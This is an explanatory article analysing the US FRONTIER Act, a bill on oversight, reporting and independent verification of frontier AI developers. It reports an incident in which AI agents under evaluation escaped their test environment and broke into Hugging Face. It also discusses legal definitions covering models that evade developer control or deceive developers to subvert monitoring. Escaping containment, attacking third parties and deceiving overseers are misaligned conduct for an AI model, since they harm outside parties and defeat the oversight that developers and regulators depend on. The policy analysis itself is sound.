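# The FRONTIER Act and independent verification of frontier AI in the United States

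## What is the FRONTIER Act?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in the United States House of Representatives that would place the companies building the most powerful AI models under federal oversight. The name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Developers would have to publish information about the catastrophic risks of their models and report serious safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body, to continually assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

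Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana joined them, as did Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred the bill the same day to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Congress has not passed it. On 19 November 2026, Trahan's office published changes (the November revision) to the text as introduced (the July bill).

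In ordinary usage, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of what developers can currently build, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the July bill, defines the term more precisely as a model that a developer has trained on broad data, for a wide range of tasks, using more than 10^26 computing operations. Catastrophic risk means, in short, a foreseeable risk that one incident involving such a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model could contribute to such an incident by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

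### Checking a developer's safety claims

Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Nobody can tell what the model is able or inclined to do just by reading those numbers, so people have to test it. The developer runs most of the tests, sometimes on versions the public never uses, and decides how much to publish. Customers and academics can test the released product, but they cannot see the developer's tests that went badly or what the model did when employees used it in-house.

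Published safety documents are of limited help. California already requires frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a set of documented protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a document that describes its practices only in cursory, general terms (Bullock, 2026). *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the nonprofit Fathom, argues more broadly that outsiders depend almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. Fathom has long promoted IVOs and so has a stake in that diagnosis, but the xAI case supports it.

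There are several ways to check a developer, and each tests something different. For example, a framework might commit a company to testing every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon and withholding any model that scores above a set level.

Under self-assessment, the company runs the test, reads the result and reports that it kept its promise. In a compliance audit, an outside firm checks the records to establish whether the company ran the test and withheld the model. The audit does not assess whether the promise was adequate, so a company that set the level for withholding the model far too high would still pass.

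In an assessment of adequacy, the assessor judges whether the promise itself is good enough. This means asking whether the test would catch a dangerous model, whether the level is low enough, and what else could go wrong. The July bill sets an acceptable mitigation standard, which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk after mitigation. Applying this standard is much harder than checking whether promises were kept, and two competent assessors could reach different answers.

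Government testing differs in that officials test the model themselves, and they can draw on classified knowledge that a private assessor may lack.

The July bill would use self-assessment for every frontier developer, add a yearly compliance audit for large ones, and an IVO's assessment of adequacy for the very largest. It includes no routine government testing. The government would license the IVOs and read their reports, so the quality of the IVOs matters a great deal.

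### How the bill came about

Obernolte had wanted a national AI law that would displace state ones and, by Bullock's account, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. Trahan acted because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In a late May newspaper article, summarised by her office, she described a model too dangerous for public release, able to identify thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems and browsers. Yet no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy such systems, nobody independently audited the companies' safety claims, and no agency had clear authority to step in. Her example also illustrates the lack of independent checking, since the news of what Mythos could do came with Anthropic's own announcement.

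The White House moved first, with an executive order on AI and security that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 after postponing a nearly identical one in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up voluntary federal reviews. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The section on these reviews does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. The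 tests cover only cyber capabilities.

Two days later, on 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The four colleagues listed as supporters in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) later co-sponsored the July bill. The 269-page draft had four titles, covering frontier AI governance, workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. Bullock counts 45 sections, on subjects from catastrophic risk to AI literacy in schools.

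The voluntary approach came under strain almost immediately. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Mythos 5 was also withdrawn, and that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Bullock took no position on whether the export controls were wise, but he objected that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and that the company got no due process. He thought this was the best argument yet for a statute, though he considered the draft's displacement of state laws too sweeping to pass as written.

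The sponsors asked for comments on the draft, and the bill followed seven weeks later. Trahan called the draft "an opening bid, not a final answer" in an interview with Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press (*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Her office had set up an email address for feedback and she planned round tables, but she declined to set a deadline. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Much of the criticism concerned preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. On 17 June, a coalition of groups from her state, including Common Cause Massachusetts and the Disability Law Center, sent her a letter of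 protest, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Hendrix also reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

Some of the draft advanced through other bills. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026) lists ten AI bills that the House science committee considered on 25 June. InsideLowell's *House Panel Approves Key Trahan AI Priorities* reported that several of the bills the committee approved contained priorities from the draft, including one on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing and standards body.

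In the official announcement in late July, the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such incidents should not be kept private. She did not name the system, but she evidently meant the incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

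### What the sponsors kept, dropped and tightened

The July bill reworks the core of the draft's first title. The sponsors kept the published frameworks, the reports on new models, the incident reports, the licensed IVOs and the preemption of some state laws. The acceptable mitigation standard survived almost word for word. So did civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, the right of state attorneys general to receive reports and bring enforcement actions, and broad immunity from lawsuits for IVOs.

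They dropped the workforce, cybersecurity and research titles. From the first title they also removed provisions on AI fraud and free speech, and a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. Bullock had criticised the whistleblower section as too weak because it protected only employees who report a violation of federal law, not those who report a serious but lawful danger. Its removal is odd, because he understood Trahan's office to be open to fixing it. The July bill has no whistleblower section, but it would set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including employees, could report an incident.

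The July bill also changes the regulator. Under the draft, CAISI would have written the rules for IVOs and licensed them, with $100 million a year. Its current budget is $15 million, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The July bill gives this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, and authorises no money for the office beyond fees to cover the cost of registering developers. Congress could fund the office separately, but the office will need expensive technical staff to judge the testing plans of would-be IVOs. The draft's main provisions would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, while the July bill has no expiry date.

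Several duties became stricter:

- Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model. The draft allowed 15 days.
- An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The draft gave it seven days to alert the Attorney General.
- The draft exempted developers with $50 million or less in yearly revenue. The July bill's lowest tier has no revenue floor, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would still have to report.
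- The regulator must now set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, where the draft merely permitted rules on their quality. This bears directly on thin documents like xAI's.
- Help in making a cyber weapon joined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the definition of catastrophic risk, a change that fits the worry over Mythos.

The power to suspend or restrict a model was not in the draft. Bullock had complained that a developer could hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the auditor's advice. Emergency orders address that complaint only for imminent dangers.

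The sponsors loosened the scheme in one important way, by requiring fewer developers to use a licensed IVO. Under the draft, an IVO would have both audited compliance and assessed adequacy for every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The July bill separates the two jobs. Large developers need only the compliance audit, which a firm without a licence may carry out, and only very large developers need an IVO. A developer with steady revenue of $1 billion a year would have needed an IVO under the draft but would not under the July bill, which raises the threshold to $5 billion over 36 months and adds a spending test.

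Peters, a sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with making the bill better. The changes to the text partly support this. The earlier version preempted all state laws "specifically regulating" model development, while the later one preempts state laws on only three subjects, which is close to what Bullock had asked for. Subramanyam, another sponsor, called the result "not perfect" and only a first step.

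### The July bill in outline

The bill has nine sections, which the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes. Sections 1 and 2 contain the title and definitions. Section 3 gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on the minimum contents of frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger further duties. Section 4 covers publication, compliance audits, incident reports and registration, and section 5 covers the IVOs. Under section 6, each tier of developer also carries the duties of the tiers below it. Section 7 requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report yearly on whether enough IVOs exist and whether they are independent of the AI industry. Section 8 creates the emergency orders, which could apply to frontier developers of any size. Section 9 bars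 states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers above set levels of revenue and AI spending | A published frontier AI framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular reports on catastrophic risk from internal use |
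| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers above much higher levels of both | An IVO's continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor. Very large developers would have at least a year to hire an IVO, starting on the day the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. The deadline for hiring an IVO would therefore never take effect if no applicant earned a licence.

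## Which companies and models would it cover?

The July bill identifies models by the amount of computing used to develop them, and it sorts their developers by revenue and AI spending. Most of its duties concern catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so it largely excludes other harms, however serious. Nearly all of these rules are in Section 2, and several are looser than they appear.

### The computing threshold

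Each of the 10^26 operations in the definition of a frontier model is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Engineers usually estimate the total for a training run with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to produce the model's prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many current models pass each token through only some of their parameters, and for those models the estimate uses only the active ones. A model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

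6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens the total is 0.96 × 10^26, and the same model falls outside the bill.

A well-funded start-up could afford to cross the threshold, though most universities could not. Suppose a developer rents 25,000 AI chips at $2 an hour each, and each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run that reaches the threshold would take about 116 days and cost about $140 million.

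Later training counts towards the total. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the initial run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a frontier model, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone. This rule is sensible because developers now put much of their computing into the later stages. However, the six-times estimate fits reinforcement learning poorly, because much of the computing goes into generating attempts, including failed ones that the developer discards. The July bill does not specify how to count operations, so the choice of method could determine whether the law applies to a model near the threshold.

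It is also unclear whether a company becomes a frontier developer by modifying another company's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to build and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. The result is a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But a frontier developer is an entity that "has trained" such a model or begun to, and a little fine-tuning may not be enough to meet that definition. If it is, many small companies would have to file reports.

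By contrast, the definition would probably not cover a small model that gained much of a frontier model's ability through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The definition mentions the original training run and later modifications, but not the computing used to produce the training data.

The July bill would not cover specialised models, however much computing they use, because a frontier model must be general in its training data and purpose. A model trained only on genetic sequences would not qualify, even if it could help someone design a biological weapon. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26, like the bill, but unlike the bill it set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

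A company can count as a frontier developer without releasing a model or being American. The bill applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which seems to include a Chinese developer that sells model access to customers in the United States, though collecting a fine from that developer could be difficult.

### The revenue and spending tests

The two upper tiers add financial conditions, which a developer must meet over the preceding 36 months:

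- A large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Both conditions apply in each case. The figures include those of affiliated companies, and the 36-month window moves forward on the first day of every month.

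The revenue can come from anything, so an online retailer that trained a frontier model would count all its sales. The spending test covers the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation of any AI, not just frontier models, regardless of how the spending is accounted for. A company that pays $4 billion for a data centre to train models cannot reduce the figure by spreading the cost over several years. The test does not mention the cost of running a finished model for customers. Since the same chips can both train models and run them, companies would have to divide their costs between the two uses, with some discretion over how.

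A draft federal statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball uses a narrower measure. It counts only spending that standard accounting rules recognise and that goes mainly to frontier AI research and development. This figure would be easier to check against audited accounts than the July bill's, but companies could also reduce it more easily through bookkeeping.

Three invented developers show how the tests combine:

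| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | 6 × 10^26 | $14 billion | $40 billion | Very large |
| Business software firm | 2 × 10^26 | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | Large |
| Research laboratory funded by investors | 4 × 10^26 | $5 million | $12 billion | Frontier developer only |

The laboratory has fewer duties than the software firm, although it has trained a bigger model and spent nearly five times as much. With $12 billion to spend, it can afford auditors, so it does not need the relief that a revenue floor reasonably gives to companies that cannot.

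This case is plausible. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls it the "Ilya loophole" after Ilya Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, was reportedly valued at $32 billion and had a website of about 320 words. The July bill dropped the June draft's revenue floor for the lowest tier. According to the commentary, this closes the loophole, and the public can expect to find out what Sutskever has been doing.

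Developers in the lowest tier do not have to register, and they publish a report only when they deploy a model. A laboratory in this tier that released nothing would mainly have to report critical safety incidents, and the Under Secretary might not know that it had crossed the threshold. The Canary Institute plans to ask the sponsors to extend registration to the lowest tier, which would help the Under Secretary identify such laboratories.

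The large tier would cover more developers that spend heavily but earn little because the revenue floor fell from $500 million a year in the June draft to $50 million over three years. The commentary credits the new spending test with catching these developers, but a developer must meet that test in addition to the revenue test, so adding it can only make a tier smaller.

### Which real companies probably qualify

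No company publishes its AI spending as the bill defines it, and the leading developers rarely disclose how much computing they use. Any list of covered companies therefore involves some guesswork. The Canary Institute puts the top tier at roughly five companies without naming them. In a remark quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte said that the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", but he gave no number.

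Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are almost certainly in the top tier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic each take in many billions of dollars a year. Meta very probably belongs there too. It earned about $165 billion in 2024, nearly all from advertising, and has spent tens of billions on AI data centres. The fifth is probably xAI. Its own revenue is small compared with its spending, but Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, whose revenue would easily put xAI over the $5 billion threshold if the two count as affiliates.

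The count of five may be too low. Amazon and Microsoft build their own models and would pass both financial tests, so either would join the top tier once it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, which it may already have done.

Fewer companies seem to fit the middle tier. A developer in this tier must have spent at least $1 billion on AI without meeting all of the top tier's conditions. The French company Mistral might be an example, if it has trained a large enough model. If the middle tier is as small as it looks, most developers that need a yearly compliance audit will also need an IVO.

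### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The developer's work only has to contribute materially to the harm. Storing a model counts as part of that work, which matters if someone steals the model. Property can be intangible, such as data, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage.

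The July bill requires all the harm to come from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft had no such rule, whereas the frontier AI laws of California and New York and a similar Illinois bill did. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly opens its definition of catastrophic risk with the same words as the July bill.

The definition covers three kinds of model conduct. The first is helping with a weapon, if that help is not publicly available. The second is carrying out a cyberattack, or doing anything without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or a user.

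The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, harm from a model working with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and information that people can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If other foundation models counted as sources, a developer could defend a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

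Suppose a man with some laboratory training uses a chatbot to help him grow a pathogen, then kills 200 people with it. The case fits the definition if the chatbot gave him a method he could not have found elsewhere, but the exclusion applies if it repeated a published paper. More likely, the chatbot would gather scattered facts, spot his mistakes and suggest what to try next. That case should probably count because nobody has published that coaching, even though every fact is public, but a developer's lawyers could argue otherwise.

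Suppose a company lets a model run a chemical plant, and the model misreads a sensor and releases a gas that kills 80 people. The definition probably does not cover this, though most people would call it a catastrophe. Nobody made a weapon or attacked a computer, and the model stayed under its operator's control. An accidental release is not murder or assault, and the definition does not list manslaughter. The bill targets misuse and models that attack people or escape, and it largely ignores accidents.

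Small harms that add up are the hardest case. If 1,000 criminals use the same model to write ransomware and each does $2 million of damage, the total is $2 billion, but the harms do not count because they are 1,000 separate incidents. If one model acting alone cheats 400,000 people out of $3,000 each, the loss is $1.2 billion, and theft by false pretence is on the list. The House of Representatives text does not define "incident", so it is unclear whether this is one incident or 400,000. One incident seems the more natural reading for a single campaign by a single model.

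Without the single-incident rule, the bill would turn into a general product safety law, because almost any widely used product would eventually reach 50 serious injuries across separate incidents. The Canary Institute suspects that the sponsors set the harm thresholds about as low as they thought politically possible.

The definition covers what could happen as well as what has happened. OpenAI's agents did far less than $1 billion of damage when they broke into Hugging Face, but they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight. An assessor could reasonably treat the break-in as evidence that a more capable model might do far worse. Developers would also have to report some incidents that cause no harm.

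### Raising the thresholds but never lowering them

The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review whether an increase is warranted and publish the decision with its reasons. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. Under the June draft, the director of CAISI would instead have recommended each year, starting by January 2028, whether to update the main definitions.

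Allowing only increases is a problem because training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose a model needs 4 × 10^26 operations today to reach a dangerous level of hacking skill, and better methods halve that number every year. In two years, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 10^26 operations, which is no longer above the threshold. The spending tests have the same weakness, since a developer that can build such a model for less may never reach $10 billion.

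Cheaper hardware, by contrast, does not change how many operations a model needs, but it lets more companies afford them. If the price of computing fell by three quarters, the $140 million run described above would cost $35 million, and the FRONTIER Act would start to apply to much smaller developers. Some of their models might pose little danger by then, for example because everyone had already fixed the software flaws that such a model could find. It would then be reasonable to raise the threshold. Inflation is also a good reason to raise the dollar amounts.

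There are reasons both to raise and to lower the thresholds, and the bill partly acknowledges this. It tells the Under Secretary to set them to cover the developers and models that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms. But if a dangerous model fell below 10^26, the Under Secretary would have no way to cover it.

The Canary Institute wants officials to be able to lower the computing threshold, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also notes that the Act would only let them raise it. The best argument for the present wording is that it protects small developers. An official could not suddenly bring them under the law, and Congress would still decide whom to regulate.

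As the bill stands, lowering the computing threshold would take a new Act of Congress. One middle way would be for Congress to let the Under Secretary lower it as far as a fixed minimum, which would leave small developers with some protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes laws of this kind, in which Congress sets a basic definition and an agency then writes and updates a more technical one.

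### Drafting errors

The copy of the bill that Trahan's office posted contains several mistakes. The most striking is in the computing threshold, which appears as "10✖26". Read literally, that is 260 operations, and every foundation model would qualify. The office's summary of the bill gives the intended number, 10^26.

The bill also refers to lettered subsections of section 2 that do not exist, because the definitions there are numbered. For instance, the definition of a frontier developer relies on "subsection (l)" for the computing threshold. Each letter's place in the alphabet matches the number of a definition. "(l)" corresponds to the twelfth, frontier model; "(o)" to the fifteenth, large frontier developer; and "(v)" to the twenty-second, very large frontier developer. Presumably the drafters changed letters to numbers and forgot to update the references. The LessWrong post also notes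 that the list of conditions for licensing an IVO ends in "and" with nothing after it, which may mean that someone deleted a condition.

The posted copy dates from 22 July, the day before the bill's introduction, and has a blank where the bill number should be. The official House print, which the tracking site BillTrack50 lists as dated 5 August, may have corrected some of these errors. Even if it did not, courts can usually look past a mistake when the intended meaning is this obvious.

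The definition of an affiliate could cause more trouble, because it does not look like a mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which seems to leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. The Illinois bill avoids this problem by referring to control "directly or indirectly". So does Ball's draft, which also defines control, for example as holding at least 25 percent of the votes. The July bill does not define control.

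The gap matters most for a laboratory with no revenue of its own. If a technology company with $20 billion in revenue owned such a laboratory directly, the laboratory could argue that it belonged in the lowest tier because its parent was not an affiliate.

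## What would developers have to publish and report?

Section 4 of the July bill sets out the duties that do not involve a licensed verifier. Developers would have to publish some documents and send others only to the government. Much of this would be familiar to them, because California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

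| Duty | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | Every frontier developer | By the time of deployment |
| Report of a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary | Every frontier developer | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Report to law enforcement, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | 24 hours after discovery |
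| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | One year after enactment, or 90 days after becoming large if that is later |
| Compliance audit | Large developers | Auditor hired by the same date as the framework, then every year |
| Registration | Large developers | Same date as the framework, renewed every year |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |

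Very large developers would have all of these duties as well as an IVO's assessment.

### The report on a new model

The report on a new model would include routine details, such as the model's release date, the languages it supports and a way to contact the developer. The important part would cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part in them.

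However, the developer only has to list assessments it conducted under its frontier AI framework, and only large developers must have a framework. A developer in the lowest tier, even one with billions of dollars to spend, could therefore publish a complete report without mentioning catastrophic risk.

A developer deploys a model by making it available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that used a powerful model only in-house would therefore not have to publish a report. If it released the model confidentially for security reasons, it could postpone publication until a wider release, but it would have to give the Under Secretary the report by the time the confidential release began. That seems sensible for a model like Mythos.

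A modification is substantial if it significantly changes how the developer deploys the model and calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model could qualify. It is less clear whether further training would qualify if it made the model much better at hacking but didn't change how customers used it. Developers update their models often, so the Under Secretary's criteria matter a lot.

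The bill bans developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements or conveying a false impression in these reports. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban does not cover frameworks, incident reports or summaries of internal risk. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency, which should deter false reports to the Under Secretary. Leaving out frameworks is the more serious omission, because the public and the auditor would both rely on them.

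Developers could redact any document they publish under section 4 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, their risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the missing text for five years, and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The term "risk-prevention mechanisms" is broad and could cover most of what a reader would want to know about a model's safeguards. The bill lets officials ask for a review of excessive redactions in an IVO's report, but section 4 has no such procedure for developers' documents.

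### Frameworks for large developers

A large developer's framework would have to apply to all its frontier models. It would explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them, and factors the results into its decisions to release a model or use it in-house. It would also have to cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the internal management needed to carry out these processes.

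The developer would also have to comply with its framework, which would make the promises in it legally binding. If a company promised to withhold any model that scored above a set level on a biological weapons test, releasing such a model would violate federal law.

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and has not done so. If the July bill were in force and OpenAI's framework promised these assessments, failing to publish them would be a violation. OpenAI would have either left required results out of its report on the new model or broken its own framework by skipping the assessments. Outsiders could spot the violation because the promise was public.

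The disadvantage is that companies would have a reason to promise less. A developer could also weaken its framework shortly before releasing a model. Nobody would have to approve the change, and if it was material, the developer would have 30 days after making it to publish a justification, which could be after the release.

The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks could prevent the worst of this. The requirements must address every topic on the bill's list, and the Under Secretary would review them at least once a year. But it is unclear whether they could set a limit, such as a maximum score on a biological weapons test, or could only require developers to set their own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as having no binding federal safety standards, even after the November revision.

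Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to leaving so much to the companies. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI president Brad Carson argues that developers have a strong incentive to release risky systems and should perhaps not be the ones to weigh the harms and benefits. His objection applies most strongly to the middle tier, where no IVO would judge whether the framework was good enough.

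### The yearly compliance audit

The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other. The developer would pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the results. The auditor would also need experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, which may rule out many ordinary accounting firms unless they start hiring such experts.

The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security reasons, the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who cannot keep notes may struggle to defend a critical finding later. The bill requires security restrictions on an IVO to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, but it does not apply this requirement to restrictions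 on a compliance auditor.

The audit report would have to state whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, a standard that allows for minor lapses. It would also have to explain any material deviations and examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. The lead auditor would sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy.

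These rules have two problems. First, the Attorney General, who would bring any federal case against the developer, is entitled only to the redacted version, although the Under Secretary would get the full one and could presumably share it. Second, a developer must hire its first auditor by the date it must publish its framework, so the first audit might cover a framework that the developer has not had time to violate. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

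These details may change. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which broadly supports the bill, asked for clearer auditing provisions in a statement that Rep. Lori Trahan's office included in *What They're Saying*.

### Registration and reports on internal use

A large developer would have to register and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. Registration would require basic information about its offices, contacts and owners. A private company would have to name everyone who has owned at least 5 percent of it at any time in the past five years, while a public company would name only current owners of at least 50 percent. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered developers, which would make it clearer whom the law covers.

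The summaries of risk from internal use are more important. A company can use a model to write code or run experiments for months before releasing it, and may never release it. The confidential summaries would give the government regular information about such models.

However, the developer would write the summaries itself, and the bill does not specify what they must contain. A developer could meet the literal requirement by writing a page in which it concludes that the risk was low. For very large developers, an IVO would also assess internal use, so this weakness mainly affects the middle tier.

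### Penalties

Each violation of section 4 could cost a developer up to $1 million, and each day a violation continues would count as another violation. A developer that published a required report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, would have to sue for the fine and could also ask the court to order compliance. The Under Secretary could not impose the fine. A federal case would take priority over a state case about the same violation.

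Daily penalties work well for missing documents but are harder to apply to a single bad decision, such as releasing a model that the developer's framework required it to withhold. The size of the penalty for such a release would depend on whether the violation ended with the release or continued for as long as the model stayed available.

The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. The larger penalty applies to any violation of "this section", which includes the registration rules, but courts usually prefer the more specific provision.

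### What counts as a critical safety incident?

Under the House of Representatives text, any of four things is a critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, modifies or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- There is a loss of control of a frontier model.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

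The 72 hours would start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it could not wait for a full investigation before reporting. The first report could be short, giving the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer could amend it later. But a company with poor monitoring might never learn enough for the 72 hours to start.

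The 24-hour rule has a drafting problem. The bill presents it as an exception to the 72-hour rule, and the urgent report goes to law enforcement, not to the Under Secretary. A developer could argue that after reporting a life-threatening incident to law enforcement, it no longer had to tell the Under Secretary. The sponsors surely did not intend this, and they could fix it by explicitly requiring both reports.

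### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the break-in (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In August, OpenAI, which had previously opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

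The July bill has no such condition. If it had been in force and the agents had run on a frontier model, would OpenAI have had to report the break-in?

The rule on weights probably would not have required a report. A developer reports incidents involving its own frontier models, so if the agents had reached another company's weights, that company would have had to report it. The rule on catastrophic harm would not have applied either, because the damage was far below $1 billion and nobody died.

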